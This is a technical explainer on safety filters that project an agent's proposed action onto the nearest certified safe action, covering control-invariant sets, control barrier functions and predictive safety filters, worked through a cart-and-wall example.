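# Projecting an agent's action onto the closest safe action: control barrier functions and model predictive control as safety filters

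## What does it mean to replace an action with the closest safe one?

A safety filter is software that sits between an agent and the machine the agent controls. Many times a second, the agent proposes an action, such as a motor torque or a steering angle, and the filter checks it against a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. If the filter can certify the action as safe, it passes the action through; otherwise it substitutes a different one. In action projection, the substitute is the certified safe action closest to the proposed one.

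A safety filter lets designers build the agent for performance and leave the proof of safety to the filter, which is usually simpler. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the filter gets no harder as the agent grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work each time they change the agent. They add that a filter should raise confidence in a system, but that designers still need some confidence in the agent itself.

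The agent can be almost anything that issues commands. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) mentions controllers that specialists design by hand, learned controllers, and people. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, filter the output of a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), the agent is a human driver in a racing simulator, and the filter adjusts the driver's steering and pedal inputs.

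### Allowed states can already be doomed

A cart moves along a straight track that ends at a wall. Its state, meaning the variables that suffice to predict its motion, consists of the gap d to the wall and the speed v towards it. The action u is the cart's acceleration towards the wall, which can be anywhere from −5 to +5 m/s², with negative values for braking. The dynamics are the rules by which the state changes. Here, the gap shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u. The only safety rule is that the cart must not run into the wall, so the allowed states are those with d ≥ 0.

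At 10 m/s the cart needs v²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If the gap is 8 m, the cart has not hit anything yet and its state is allowed, but even with full braking it will hit the wall 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues work through the same situation with a car and call such states "inevitable collision states". *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines the term for aircraft as a state from which every path the aircraft can physically fly eventually passes through a forbidden state.

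A filter that only checked whether the next state is allowed would therefore act too late. If it looked a tenth of a second ahead, it would first intervene with about 1 m of track left, but the cart needs 10 m to stop.

### Control-invariant sets

The remedy is to confine the cart to a smaller set of states that it can always stay inside. A set is control-invariant if, for every state in it, some admissible action leads to a next state that is also in it. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses this one-step definition. A safety filter needs a control-invariant set that contains only allowed states.

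For the cart, one such set consists of the allowed states in which v² ≤ 10d or the cart is standing still or moving away from the wall. While the cart brakes as hard as it can, the quantity 10d − v² stays constant, because the shrinking gap lowers it at the rate 10v and the falling speed raises it at the same rate. If the quantity starts at zero or above, the gap is still zero or above when the cart stops, so the cart stops at the wall or short of it. If it starts below zero, the cart could stop only at a negative gap, beyond the wall, and milder braking would not help. The set therefore contains every state from which the cart can stay safe, and it is the largest control-invariant set among the allowed states. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) call it the maximal safe set in *The Safety Filter*; other authors call it the viability kernel.

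Smaller control-invariant sets are easy to find but often useless. For example, the set of all states in which a robot stands still without touching anything is control-invariant, because the robot can stay in it by never moving. Hsu and colleagues note that some customers might not want a robot restricted to this set.

An action is safe in a given state if it keeps the next state inside the chosen set. Suppose the filter acts every 0.1 seconds and the cart, travelling at 10 m/s, holds its acceleration constant in between. With the largest set, the safe actions are as follows.

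| Gap to the wall | Safe accelerations towards the wall |
|---|---|
| 8 m | none |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² only |
| 10.5 m | −5 to about −2.5 m/s² |
| 11 m | −5 to 0 m/s² |
| 12 m | −5 to about 4.8 m/s² |
| 12.1 m or more | all, −5 to 5 m/s² |

In the 11 m row, coasting for a tenth of a second uses up 1 m and leaves exactly the 10 m that the cart needs to stop, so the cart can safely coast but not accelerate. The table also shows that, at this speed, the filter goes from allowing any action to forcing full braking over about two metres of track.

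### The projection problem

Write x for the current state, p for the proposed action and C(x) for the set of actions that the filter can certify in that state. The filter then solves:

minimise the distance between u and p, over all actions u in C(x).

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) states the problem in this general form and leaves the distance function open. If p is already in C(x), the closest certified action is p itself, so no separate rule is needed to let safe actions through. With the cart 11 m from the wall, a proposal of −2 m/s² goes through unchanged, while +3 m/s² becomes 0.

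The shape of C(x) affects how hard the problem is. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The interval from −5 to 0 is convex, but the safe steering angles of a car heading straight for a tree may not be, because left and right are both safe and the angles between them are not. When C(x) is convex and closed, and distance is Euclidean, there is exactly one closest action, and a solver that keeps moving to better nearby candidates cannot get stuck at an inferior one.

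The most convenient case is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function, here the squared distance from the proposed action p, under constraints that are linear in the action u. Each constraint then has a flat boundary in the space of actions. With a single constraint a·u ≤ b, the solution has a formula. If p violates the constraint, the closest safe action is p − ((a·p − b)/‖a‖²)a, the point reached by moving p perpendicularly onto the boundary.

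If the cart could also accelerate sideways, parallel to the wall, a filter that had to forbid any acceleration towards the wall would change a proposal of 3 m/s² forwards and 2 m/s² sideways to 0 forwards and 2 sideways. It would keep the sideways acceleration because that part of the proposal is harmless.

Whether finding the closest safe action is a quadratic program depends on the dynamics and the kind of certificate. For continuous-time control barrier functions, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition that the system be control-affine, meaning its rate of change is linear in the action apart from a term that depends only on the state. Many vehicles and robots fit that description at least approximately.

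"Closest" also depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose the two components of an action must sum to at most zero, and the agent proposes 2 for each. Under the ordinary distance, the filter executes 0 and 0. If the designer weights squared changes to the first component four times as heavily as those to the second, it executes 1.2 and −1.2. Such weights are unavoidable when the components have different units, as in the work of Park and colleagues, where actions combine translation, rotation and a gripper command. Krasowski and colleagues note that there may be no sensible distance between discrete actions.

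### What the closest action leaves out

The projection problem covers only one proposal at a time. An ideal filter would minimise the total change over the whole run, which Wabersich and colleagues formulate as an optimisation over all future time. This can rarely be implemented, mainly because the filter would need every future proposal in advance. In their comparison on an inverted pendulum, the proposals swung between the largest torques in each direction for six seconds, after which a stabilising controller took over. The ideal filter, given all the proposals in advance, overrode them early on and could then execute every one unchanged from 1.8 seconds onwards. A filter that works only from the current proposal cannot plan early changes to reduce later ones.

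A small change to the action can still cause a large loss in task performance. Park and colleagues describe a robot whose filter keeps pushing it away from an obstacle without ever taking it around. The robot then ends up in situations that its learned policy handles badly. Park and colleagues kept the safety constraint and added a term to the objective that favours actions along a route past the obstacle. On a benchmark of manipulation tasks, the share of episodes that the robot finished without a collision rose from 47.2% to 49.7%, a small gain measured over ten episodes per task. Collisions still occurred in about a third of episodes with either filter, even though both treat safety as a hard constraint. The safety certificate holds for the filter's model of the scene, which in this work reduces each obstacle to an ellipsoid.

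### Why one safe step after another is enough

If the model is right, a filter that checks only the next action can still guarantee safety forever. Suppose the cart starts in a control-invariant set of allowed states, and the filter certifies exactly those actions that keep the next state in the set. Because the current state is in the set, at least one such action exists, so the projection problem has a solution. Executing that solution puts the next state in the set too. By induction, the cart never leaves the set, so every state it visits is allowed.

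Krasowski and colleagues prove their basic proposition in the same way. They count an action as certified if it leads to an allowed state that also has a certified action. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its proposals, so an agent that proposed full acceleration at every step would be just as safe as a careful one. The proof does require a safe starting state and a correct model of the dynamics. In discrete time, the designer must also ensure that the system stays safe between steps.

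Hsu and colleagues extend this reasoning to filters without an explicit control-invariant set. Every safety filter, they write, has a monitor that checks proposed actions, an intervention scheme that changes them, and a fallback policy that could keep the system safe by itself. For the cart, the natural fallback is full braking, and the monitor can check whether full braking would still stop the cart after the proposed action. Their general theorem has two conditions. First, the monitor approves an action only if the fallback can keep the system safe afterwards under every disturbance the model allows. Second, whenever the fallback's own action would pass the monitor, the intervention scheme must choose an action that also passes. If the fallback's action passes in the starting state, the system then stays safe whatever the agent proposes. The filter only has to keep the fallback available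 and may never execute it.

### Projection, replacement and masking

Projection is one of three ways to turn a certificate into a safe action. Krasowski and colleagues used these three categories to classify 47 works on provably safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Projection executes the certified action nearest to the proposal. Action replacement discards an unsafe proposal and executes something that need not resemble it, either a random certified action or the output of a fixed failsafe controller. Action masking lets the agent choose only among certified actions, so it never proposes an unsafe one. If the agent wants to accelerate at 3 m/s² with the cart 11 m from the wall, projection makes the cart coast and a braking failsafe makes it brake at 5 m/s². Under masking, the agent could only have picked an acceleration between −5 and 0 m/s².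 Masking requires a good description of the whole set of certified actions at every step, whereas replacement needs only one certified action.

Discarding the agent's action, instead of finding the closest safe one, is the natural choice when the action carries no useful information. Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn in May 2016, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up. Staying close to the unconscious pilot's inputs would have had little benefit. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) also uses replacement, in a filter for learned robot policies. The filter takes a safety rule in ordinary language and switches to a separate learned safety policy when it classifies the proposed action as breaking the rule.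 Abrupt switching has a drawback when an alert person is in control. In a study with 83 participants, Oh and colleagues found that drivers felt more in control with a filter that altered their inputs as little as possible than with one that overrode them at the last moment.

### Certified actions are only some of the safe ones

All three methods are limited by what the filter can certify. Krasowski and colleagues define certification so that the filter may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. The certified actions are therefore a subset of the safe ones, and in practice usually a proper subset.

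In the cart example, a cautious choice of safe set can make the filter block safe actions. Suppose the designer relies on only 4 m/s² of braking, perhaps because the track may be wet, and uses the set v² ≤ 8d. This set is also control-invariant, but at 10 m/s it requires a gap of 12.5 m. When the cart is 13.5 m from the wall, the filter rejects any proposed acceleration, although on a dry track even full acceleration for the next tenth of a second would be safe.

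Caution about the brakes is a deliberate choice, but more often the designer has no way to compute the largest safe set. The standard method evaluates the dynamics on a grid of states, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. A cart has two, but a legged robot or a group of vehicles has far more. Verification can also reject safe actions when it replaces the states that an action might lead to with a larger set that is easier to compute.

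Control barrier functions and predictive safety filters both work with a smaller set. A barrier function describes the set by a formula and limits how quickly the next action may move the system towards the set's edge. A predictive safety filter searches at every step for a backup plan that ends in a small region already known to be safe, without ever describing the full set.

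## How does a control barrier function limit the next action?

A barrier function condenses the safety of a state into one number. Let S be the control-invariant set in which the filter has to keep the system. The function h is positive inside S, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the cart, one such function is

h = d − v²/10 while the cart moves towards the wall, and h = d otherwise.

At 10 m/s with a 12 m gap, h is 2, so full braking would stop the cart 2 m short of the wall. The states with h ≥ 0 make up the cart's largest control-invariant set.

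As the cart moves, h changes at a rate ḣ that depends on the acceleration. A filter based on a control barrier function (CBF) limits that rate.

### What the decay term added

The underlying theorem dates back to Nagumo (1942). In the modern form that Wabersich and colleagues give, a system that starts in S under a fixed control law stays in S if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 at every point on the edge of S, meaning that the motion there does not point outwards. The theorem also requires the gradient of h, the vector of its slopes, to be non-zero on the edge. If a designer used h = d³ instead of h = d, the rate ḣ = 3d²ḋ would be zero at the wall at any speed, so the cart would meet the condition ḣ ≥ 0 even while driving into the wall.

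Nagumo's condition applies only at the edge of S, so a filter could allow every proposed action while the state is inside S and switch to a fallback controller at the edge. Wabersich and colleagues tried this on their inverted pendulum, with the fallback taking over for 0.01 seconds at a time. The pendulum stayed safe, but near the edge the torque jumped rapidly back and forth, which real hardware may be unable to do.

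Wieland and Allgöwer (2007), in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, gave the first definition of a CBF. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions* that this definition in effect required an action with ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, so that the margin h could never shrink. For the cart moving towards the wall,

ḣ = −v − (v/5)u,

and ḣ ≥ 0 means u ≤ −5 at any speed. A cart rolling at 10 m/s would have to brake as hard as it can even 100 m from the wall. Wabersich and colleagues add that the 2007 controller followed a fixed design with no place for a proposed action, so it could not serve as a safety filter.

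The change came in 2014 with a study of cruise control. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, worked with a function B that grows to infinity at the edge of the set. Earlier methods had not let B grow at all. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada allowed it to grow at a rate of up to γ/B, which is generous far from the edge and approaches zero near it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, also stated the idea for a function h that falls to zero at the edge, since unbounded values can cause trouble on an embedded computer. The condition is now usually written as

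ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a positive decay rate γ. Krasowski and colleagues print the condition without the minus sign, but in that form the margin would have to grow.

The term −α(h) lets the system approach the edge, but ever more slowly as it gets closer. On the edge itself the term vanishes and Nagumo's condition remains. For the cart with v > 0, the condition becomes

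u ≤ 5(γh/v − 1).

At 10 m/s, the largest acceleration that the filter allows is as follows. The column for γ = 0 corresponds to the 2007 condition.

| Gap to the wall | h | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | −5 m/s² | −4 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 m | −5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | −5 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | −5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

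If the agent proposes +2 m/s² at a gap of 12 m, the filter executes −4 m/s² for γ = 1 and −3 m/s² for γ = 2. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second would still leave the cart inside S, and a filter with γ = 7 or more would allow it. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and then brake harder.

### The definition and the invariance theorem

A continuously differentiable function h is a control barrier function for S if, for some α, every state in S has at least one admissible action with ḣ ≥ −α(h). The invariance theorem, as Ames and colleagues state it in their 2019 overview, guarantees that a system starting in S stays there if the control law always picks such an action and is Lipschitz continuous, and if the gradient of h is non-zero on the edge of S. Lipschitz continuity means the action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state.

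The result follows from Nagumo's theorem because h = 0 on the edge, so α(h) = 0 and the condition requires ḣ ≥ 0 there. When α(h) = γh, the result can also be proved directly. The quantity h·e^(γt) changes at the rate (ḣ + γh)·e^(γt), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so h never falls below its starting value times e^(−γt). If the cart starts with h = 2 and γ = 1, h is still at least about 0.74 after one second and about 0.10 after three, whatever the agent proposes.

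Lipschitz continuity ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution from each starting state. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a filter's output is Lipschitz continuous. The theorem also assumes that the filter updates the action continuously, but a digital filter holds each action for a short time.

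If the condition also holds in a region around S, the theorem shows that the system returns to S after a small disturbance. Outside S, h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so the condition forces h to rise. The cart's brakes are too weak for this. At 10 m/s and 8 m from the wall, h is −2, and full braking only keeps h at −2.

The converse of the theorem also holds under mild assumptions. If S is closed and bounded, the gradient of h is non-zero on the edge of S, and some control law keeps the system in S, then h is a CBF on S. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues proves this by constructing α. For each value r, the construction uses the fastest rate at which h falls among all states with h between 0 and r, which is finite because S is bounded. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) uses a similar construction. The converse can fail if S is unbounded. In the 2016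 paper's counterexample, the system always stays in an infinitely long region, but h falls faster and faster the further out the state lies, so no α bounds the rate.

The 2019 overview calls the barrier condition minimally restrictive for this reason. However, the result only shows that some α exists. The α a designer chooses can still rule out safe actions, as γ = 1 did for the cart at 12 m.

### Why the projection is a quadratic program

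In a control-affine system, the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. By the chain rule, the rate of change of h is the gradient of h times this expression:

ḣ = r(x) + s(x)·u, with r = ∇h·f and s = ∇h·g.

Here r is the rate at which h would change if the action were zero, and s measures how strongly each component of the action affects h. Papers usually write r as L_f h and s as L_g h. Both r and s depend only on the state x, which the filter treats as known when it chooses the action u. The barrier condition r + s·u ≥ −α(h) is therefore linear in u, even if h and the dynamics are nonlinear in x.

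Whether a system is control-affine can depend on which quantities the model treats as actions. A rotor's thrust grows with the square of its speed, so a drone model is not control-affine if the actions are rotor speeds, but it can be if the actions are thrusts.

With the squared distance to the proposed action p as the objective, the filter solves:

minimise ½‖u − p‖² over all u with r + s·u ≥ −α(h).

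This is a quadratic program with a single constraint, so the perpendicular projection described earlier solves it. Let m = r + s·p + α(h) be the amount by which the proposal satisfies the constraint. If m ≥ 0, the filter executes p. Otherwise, setting u = p + λs and requiring equality gives m + λ‖s‖² = 0, so the filter executes

u = p − (m/‖s‖²)s.

For the cart at 12 m and 10 m/s, r = −10 and s = −2. If the agent proposes 2 m/s² and γ = 1, then m = −10 − 4 + 2 = −12, and the formula gives 2 − 6 = −4 m/s², as in the table.

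The formula does not work where s = 0, because the action has no immediate effect on h there. The condition r ≥ −α(h) must then hold whatever the action is. For the cart, s = 0 when it stands still or moves away from the wall, and h is not falling in either case.

Programs this small are quick to solve. The 2016 paper reports that robots and scale cars solved closely related quadratic programs 200 to 1,000 times a second. Wabersich and colleagues list uses of CBF filters on four-legged robots, aerial vehicles, a robot arm in an industrial kitchen and a semi-trailer truck.

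The invariance theorem guarantees only safety, so the filtered system may not reach its goal. The filter can create a new resting point where the system settles, a problem described in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020).

### Action limits

A CBF requires every state in S to have an *admissible* action that satisfies the condition, and limits on the action can make this hard to achieve. The cart's h meets the requirement because full braking gives ḣ = 0, which satisfies the condition wherever h ≥ 0. If the brakes could supply only 4 m/s², the same h would not be a CBF, because the condition requires 5 m/s² of braking at the edge of S.

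In the 2014 cruise-control study, Ames and colleagues simulated a barrier that ignored such limits. A car with its cruise control set to 24 m/s starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind another car travelling at a constant 13.9 m/s. The safety rule is that the gap in metres must be at least half the following car's speed in km/h. With this rule alone as the barrier, the car kept the required gap, but its wheel force exceeded the comfort limit of 0.3 times the car's weight.

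A second barrier also subtracts the distance the car would lose while slowing to the leader's speed within the comfort limit, just as the cart's h subtracts its braking distance. At 24 m/s, the added barrier raises the required gap from 43 m to about 61 m. With this barrier and explicit force limits, the car obeyed both the distance rule and the comfort limit, but it started braking earlier and followed at a greater distance.

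### Rules that the action affects only indirectly

The most obvious barrier for the cart, the gap h = d, does not restrict the action. Its rate of change is −v, so the condition −v ≥ −γd does not contain the acceleration, which appears only in the gap's second derivative. Most position limits on robots have this property, because motors produce forces, which change position only by first changing velocity.

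High-order CBFs deal with this by applying the barrier condition repeatedly. For the cart, start with ψ₀ = d and define

ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + γ₁ψ₀ = γ₁d − v.

If ψ₁ stays non-negative, the gap does too, by the argument for ordinary barriers. Because ψ₁ contains the speed, its derivative contains the acceleration. Requiring ψ̇₁ + γ₂ψ₁ ≥ 0 gives

u ≤ γ₁γ₂d − (γ₁ + γ₂)v,

which is again linear in the action. The guarantee now covers only starting states in which both ψ₀ and ψ₁ are non-negative.

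In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues use a version called the exponential CBF, whose rates the designer chooses with standard tools from linear control. Their example is a simulation of the two-legged robot DURUS walking over stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres means a fall. The requirement that the foot land on a stone applies only at the end of each step, so they replace it with one that applies throughout the step. The swinging foot must stay inside one circle and outside another, and any path that obeys this rule ends on the stone. In the simulation, the barriers for both circles stayed non-negative while the step length varied.

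The repeated construction does not account for action limits. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, a gap of 12 m and a speed of 10 m/s, ψ₁ is 2, so the state meets the starting condition. But the constraint requires u ≤ 12 − 20 = −8 m/s², and the brakes can provide only 5 m/s² of deceleration. The quadratic program has no solution, even though braking at that limit would stop the cart with 2 m to spare. The 2016 paper warns of this problem and calls designing CBFs for such cases an open question.

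Choosing γ₁ = 0.5 and capping the speed at 10 m/s would fix the cart's filter, but at top speed the cart would have to stay at least 20 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance. The function d − v²/10 avoids this extra distance because it includes the braking limit.

Other ways of constructing barriers avoid the repeated derivatives. Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2022) point out that adding higher-order terms changes the safe set in complex ways. They instead build the barrier and a safe controller together, layer by layer, using backstepping. Cohen, Cosner and Ames (2024), in *Constructive Safety-Critical Control*, start from a safety rule on a chosen output of the system, such as a position, and extend it to a barrier for the full system. Their method works only if feedback can make the relation between the action and this output linear.

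### Constraints that conflict

A filter with several safety rules puts one linear constraint per rule into the quadratic program. Even if each constraint can be satisfied alone, there may be no action that satisfies them all. Suppose the cart must also never go slower than 2 m/s. At 2 m/s, the cart cannot brake without breaking this rule. But if it is one metre from the wall at that speed, the barrier h = d − v²/10 with γ = 1 requires braking at 3.5 m/s² or more, so no acceleration satisfies both rules.

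Performance goals need not conflict with safety constraints. In the cruise-control example, the optimization can violate the set-speed constraint for a penalty, but it must always satisfy the safety constraints. Conflicts between safety constraints are harder to avoid. Designers sometimes merge several barriers into one, but Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* that this can shrink the safe set and does not in general guarantee that the optimization has a solution.

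For linear systems, engineers can now check for conflicts between constraints before deployment. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers safety rules that are linear in the state and groups the constraints that restrict the same combination of action components. Each constraint in a group is a lower or upper bound on one number. If the groups are independent of each other and the action limits also reduce to a separate interval for each group, the program has a solution exactly when the largest lower bound in each group is no greater than the smallest upper bound.

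The cart's action has a single component, so all the constraints apply to it. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, the high-order constraint sets an upper bound of d − 2v, and the brakes set a lower bound of −5. The program therefore has a solution exactly when d − 2v ≥ −5. At a speed v of 10 m/s, the gap d must be at least 15 m.

Mousavi and colleagues also use a linear program to check whether a solution exists throughout a given region, and to choose the last decay rate in each chain, here γ₂, to ensure that one exists. Raising γ₂ never tightens the constraint in states that meet the starting condition, but some conflicts remain at any value of γ₂. Where ψ₁ = 0, γ₂ drops out of the cart's constraint and the required braking is γ₁v, so with γ₁ = 1 no choice of γ₂ helps at speeds above 5 m/s.

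If the check succeeds for every state that meets the starting condition, and the designer measures distance in a compatible way, the filter can find the closest safe action by clipping a few numbers to their bounds. Mousavi and colleagues prove that this filter always has a solution and keeps the system safe. Their guarantee covers linear models, but many robots and vehicles have non-linear dynamics.

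### Finding a barrier function

Everything so far assumes a valid h. For simple systems, an engineer can derive one by hand, as with the cart. Wabersich and colleagues do so for a pendulum that must stay within 0.3 radians of upright and below 0.6 radians per second. They choose an ellipse in the plane of angle and speed, then check the states where the torque has no immediate effect on h. In those states, they find that the pendulum is already swinging back towards upright.

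The resulting filter removed the switching filter's chattering, but the ellipse covers angles only up to about 0.16 radians. This limit is partly unavoidable, because the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum still beyond about 0.15 radians. But the ellipse is still noticeably smaller than the largest control-invariant set, which Wabersich and colleagues approximated on a grid.

A designer can also construct h from a known evasive manoeuvre. The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues defines h as the smallest safety margin the system would reach by carrying out the manoeuvre from the current state. For the cart, with full braking as the manoeuvre and the gap as the margin, this definition gives exactly d − v²/10. Most systems have no such formula, so the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate the gradient of h numerically, which requires much more computation as the number of state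 variables grows.

Sum-of-squares programming automates the search for h when the dynamics and the safety rules are polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, and a computer can test for this form with convex optimisation. The designer fixes the degree of h and sets up two sum-of-squares conditions, one to ensure that h is negative in every forbidden state and the other to ensure that a given controller satisfies the barrier condition throughout S.

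The second condition multiplies h by other unknowns, which makes the search non-convex. The usual remedy is to fix h and solve for the other unknowns, then fix those and improve h, and repeat. Ames and colleagues cite work that found barriers for lane keeping and cruise control this way.

The newest approach is to learn h. *Designing Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists methods that use machine learning or expert demonstrations, and others that search for counterexamples to guide the construction. A learned h still needs verification, because the invariance theorem applies only if the barrier condition holds in every state of S, not just those in the training data.

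In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) observe that finding and verifying explicit certificates scales poorly with the number of state variables and often leads to overly cautious behaviour. Their method avoids an explicit h by simulating a learned backup policy, and they tested it on systems with up to ten state variables. Wabersich and colleagues describe how to find CBFs in a principled way under action limits as an open research question.

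### Computing the closest action predictably

The one-line formula does not work with several constraints or action limits, so most filters call a general-purpose solver at every step. Mestres and colleagues note that an aircraft manufacturer would have to certify this solver for every flight condition, and that it might return its answer late or with numerical errors. They also note that reinforcement learning may run thousands of simulations in parallel, where solving a quadratic program for each action takes too long.

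The filter can avoid calling a solver at every step by using the active constraints, which are those that hold with equality at the closest safe action. Once it knows which constraints are active, it can find the action by solving a small set of linear equations. The state space therefore splits into regions, each with its own formula. The number of possible regions grows quickly with the number of constraints, up to 1,024 for ten, so the filter does not search through them all. It keeps using the current formula while a few simple tests show that the state is still in the same region, and calls a solver only when those tests fail.

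An agent's proposal can violate constraints that are not active at the closest safe action. Suppose the agent proposes (3, 1) and the constraints are u₁ ≤ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 3. The proposal violates both, but only the first is active at the closest safe action, (0, 1). A filter that treated both as active would make both hold with equality and return (0, 3), which is farther away. Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, gives a test for exactly when treating the violated constraints as the active ones yields the closest action. The test assumes that the violated constraints are linearly independent and that the program has a solution. If the test fails, the filter can try each possible set of active constraints. With two action components and ten constraints, there are at most 56 sets.

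*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) covers a single barrier constraint combined with separate limits on each actuator. The method first adds up the most that each actuator can contribute to satisfying the constraint. If the total is too small, no safe action exists, and the filter can report this so that engineers don't mistake it for a solver failure.

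If the actuators can together satisfy the constraint, the method first corrects the proposal as if there were no limits, then holds any actuator that would exceed its limit at that limit and spreads the remaining correction over the others. For example, suppose two actuators have limits of ±1.5, the agent proposes zero for both, and the constraint is 2u₁ + u₂ ≥ 4. Without limits, the closest safe action is (1.6, 0.8). Clipping u₁ to 1.5 lowers 2u₁ + u₂ to 3.8, so u₂ has to rise to 1.0 to meet the constraint.

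When the proposed action is within the actuator limits, an actuator that reaches its limit can stay there for the remaining passes, so n actuators need at most n passes. For other proposals, Autenrieb and colleagues give a related procedure that takes at most 2n steps plus a sort. Because rounding errors could make an unsafe action look safe, they check the result separately with arithmetic that tracks those errors. The check either confirms a safe action, confirms that none exists, or leaves the case unresolved. They stress that having a solution now does not ensure that one will exist later, which still depends on a valid h.

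## How does model predictive control find the closest safe action?

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller measures the state at every time step and uses a model of the system to plan a sequence of future actions. It picks the sequence that minimises a cost, such as the distance from a target plus the energy used, without breaking any limit on the states or actions. The controller executes only the first action, then measures the state again and makes a new plan. The number of steps in each plan is called the horizon.

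A predictive safety filter works the same way, but it minimizes the distance between the plan's first action and the agent's proposal. The plan includes later actions only to ensure that, after the first, the system can still reach a small set of states where a simple controller can keep it safe. Wabersich and colleagues point out that an ordinary MPC controller's predictions should ideally match what the system goes on to do, whereas a filter's plan is a backup that the system may never follow. As long as the agent proposes safe actions, the filter executes each of them and replaces the backup plan at every step.

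The backup can therefore be much simpler than the agent's task. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021), a human or a neural network races a miniature car around a track, while the filter only has to find a way back to steady driving near the centre line.

### The optimisation line by line

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate the filter in discrete time. Let F(x, u) be the state one time step after x if the system holds the action u, let N be the horizon, and let T be the terminal set in which every plan must end. Given the current state x and the proposed action p, the filter chooses actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} to

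minimise ‖u₀ − p‖

under the following conditions, where i runs from 0 to N − 1.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x₀ = x | The plan starts from the current state. |
| xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, uᵢ) | Each planned state follows from the one before it according to the model. |
| xᵢ is an allowed state | The plan breaks no safety rule on the way. |
| uᵢ is within the action limits | The machine can carry out every planned action. |
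| x_N is in T | The plan ends in the terminal set. |

Wabersich and Zeilinger add a condition that keeps the plan in regions where the model is accurate. In the full version of their filter, which allows for model errors, they also tighten the limits on states and actions along the plan.

This is the projection problem again, where C(x) is the set of first actions that can begin a plan meeting the conditions. The filter never computes all of C(x), because it needs to find only one such plan.

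If the dynamics and all the limits are linear, minimising the squared distance is a quadratic program, though a larger one than a barrier function requires. Nonlinear dynamics generally make the problem non-convex, and the solver may return a plan whose first action is not the closest safe one. That action is still safe if the plan meets every condition.

The objective depends only on the first action, so many backup plans usually give it the same value. Tearle and colleagues add a small penalty on changes between successive actions, which reduces rapid switching when the car is close to a limit. They give the distance to the proposal a much larger weight so that the penalty rarely alters a safe proposal. If the designer knows future proposals, the objective can also include the distances to those.

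### The cart with half-second steps

Suppose the cart holds each acceleration for 0.5 seconds. In one step, its speed and its gap to the wall change to

v₊ = v + 0.5u and d₊ = d − 0.5v − 0.125u.

The allowed states are those with d ≥ 0 and, in this example, v ≥ 0, so the cart may not reverse. The gap therefore never grows, so if it is non-negative at the end of a step, it was non-negative throughout the step. The terminal set is the set of allowed states in which the cart stands still. This set is control-invariant.

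At a gap of 12 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the agent proposes +2 m/s². The filter's answer depends on its horizon.

| Horizon | Action executed | Rest of the backup plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | no solution | none |
| 4 steps | −5 m/s² | −5, −5, −5 m/s² |
| 5 steps | −3 m/s² | −5, −5, −5, −2 m/s² |
| 6 steps or more | −3 m/s² | −5, −5, −5, −2 m/s², then 0 |

Each step can reduce the cart's speed by at most 2.5 m/s, so the cart needs at least four steps to stop. With a horizon of exactly four steps, the only plan that stops the cart is to brake fully at every step, which leaves it 2 m short of the wall.

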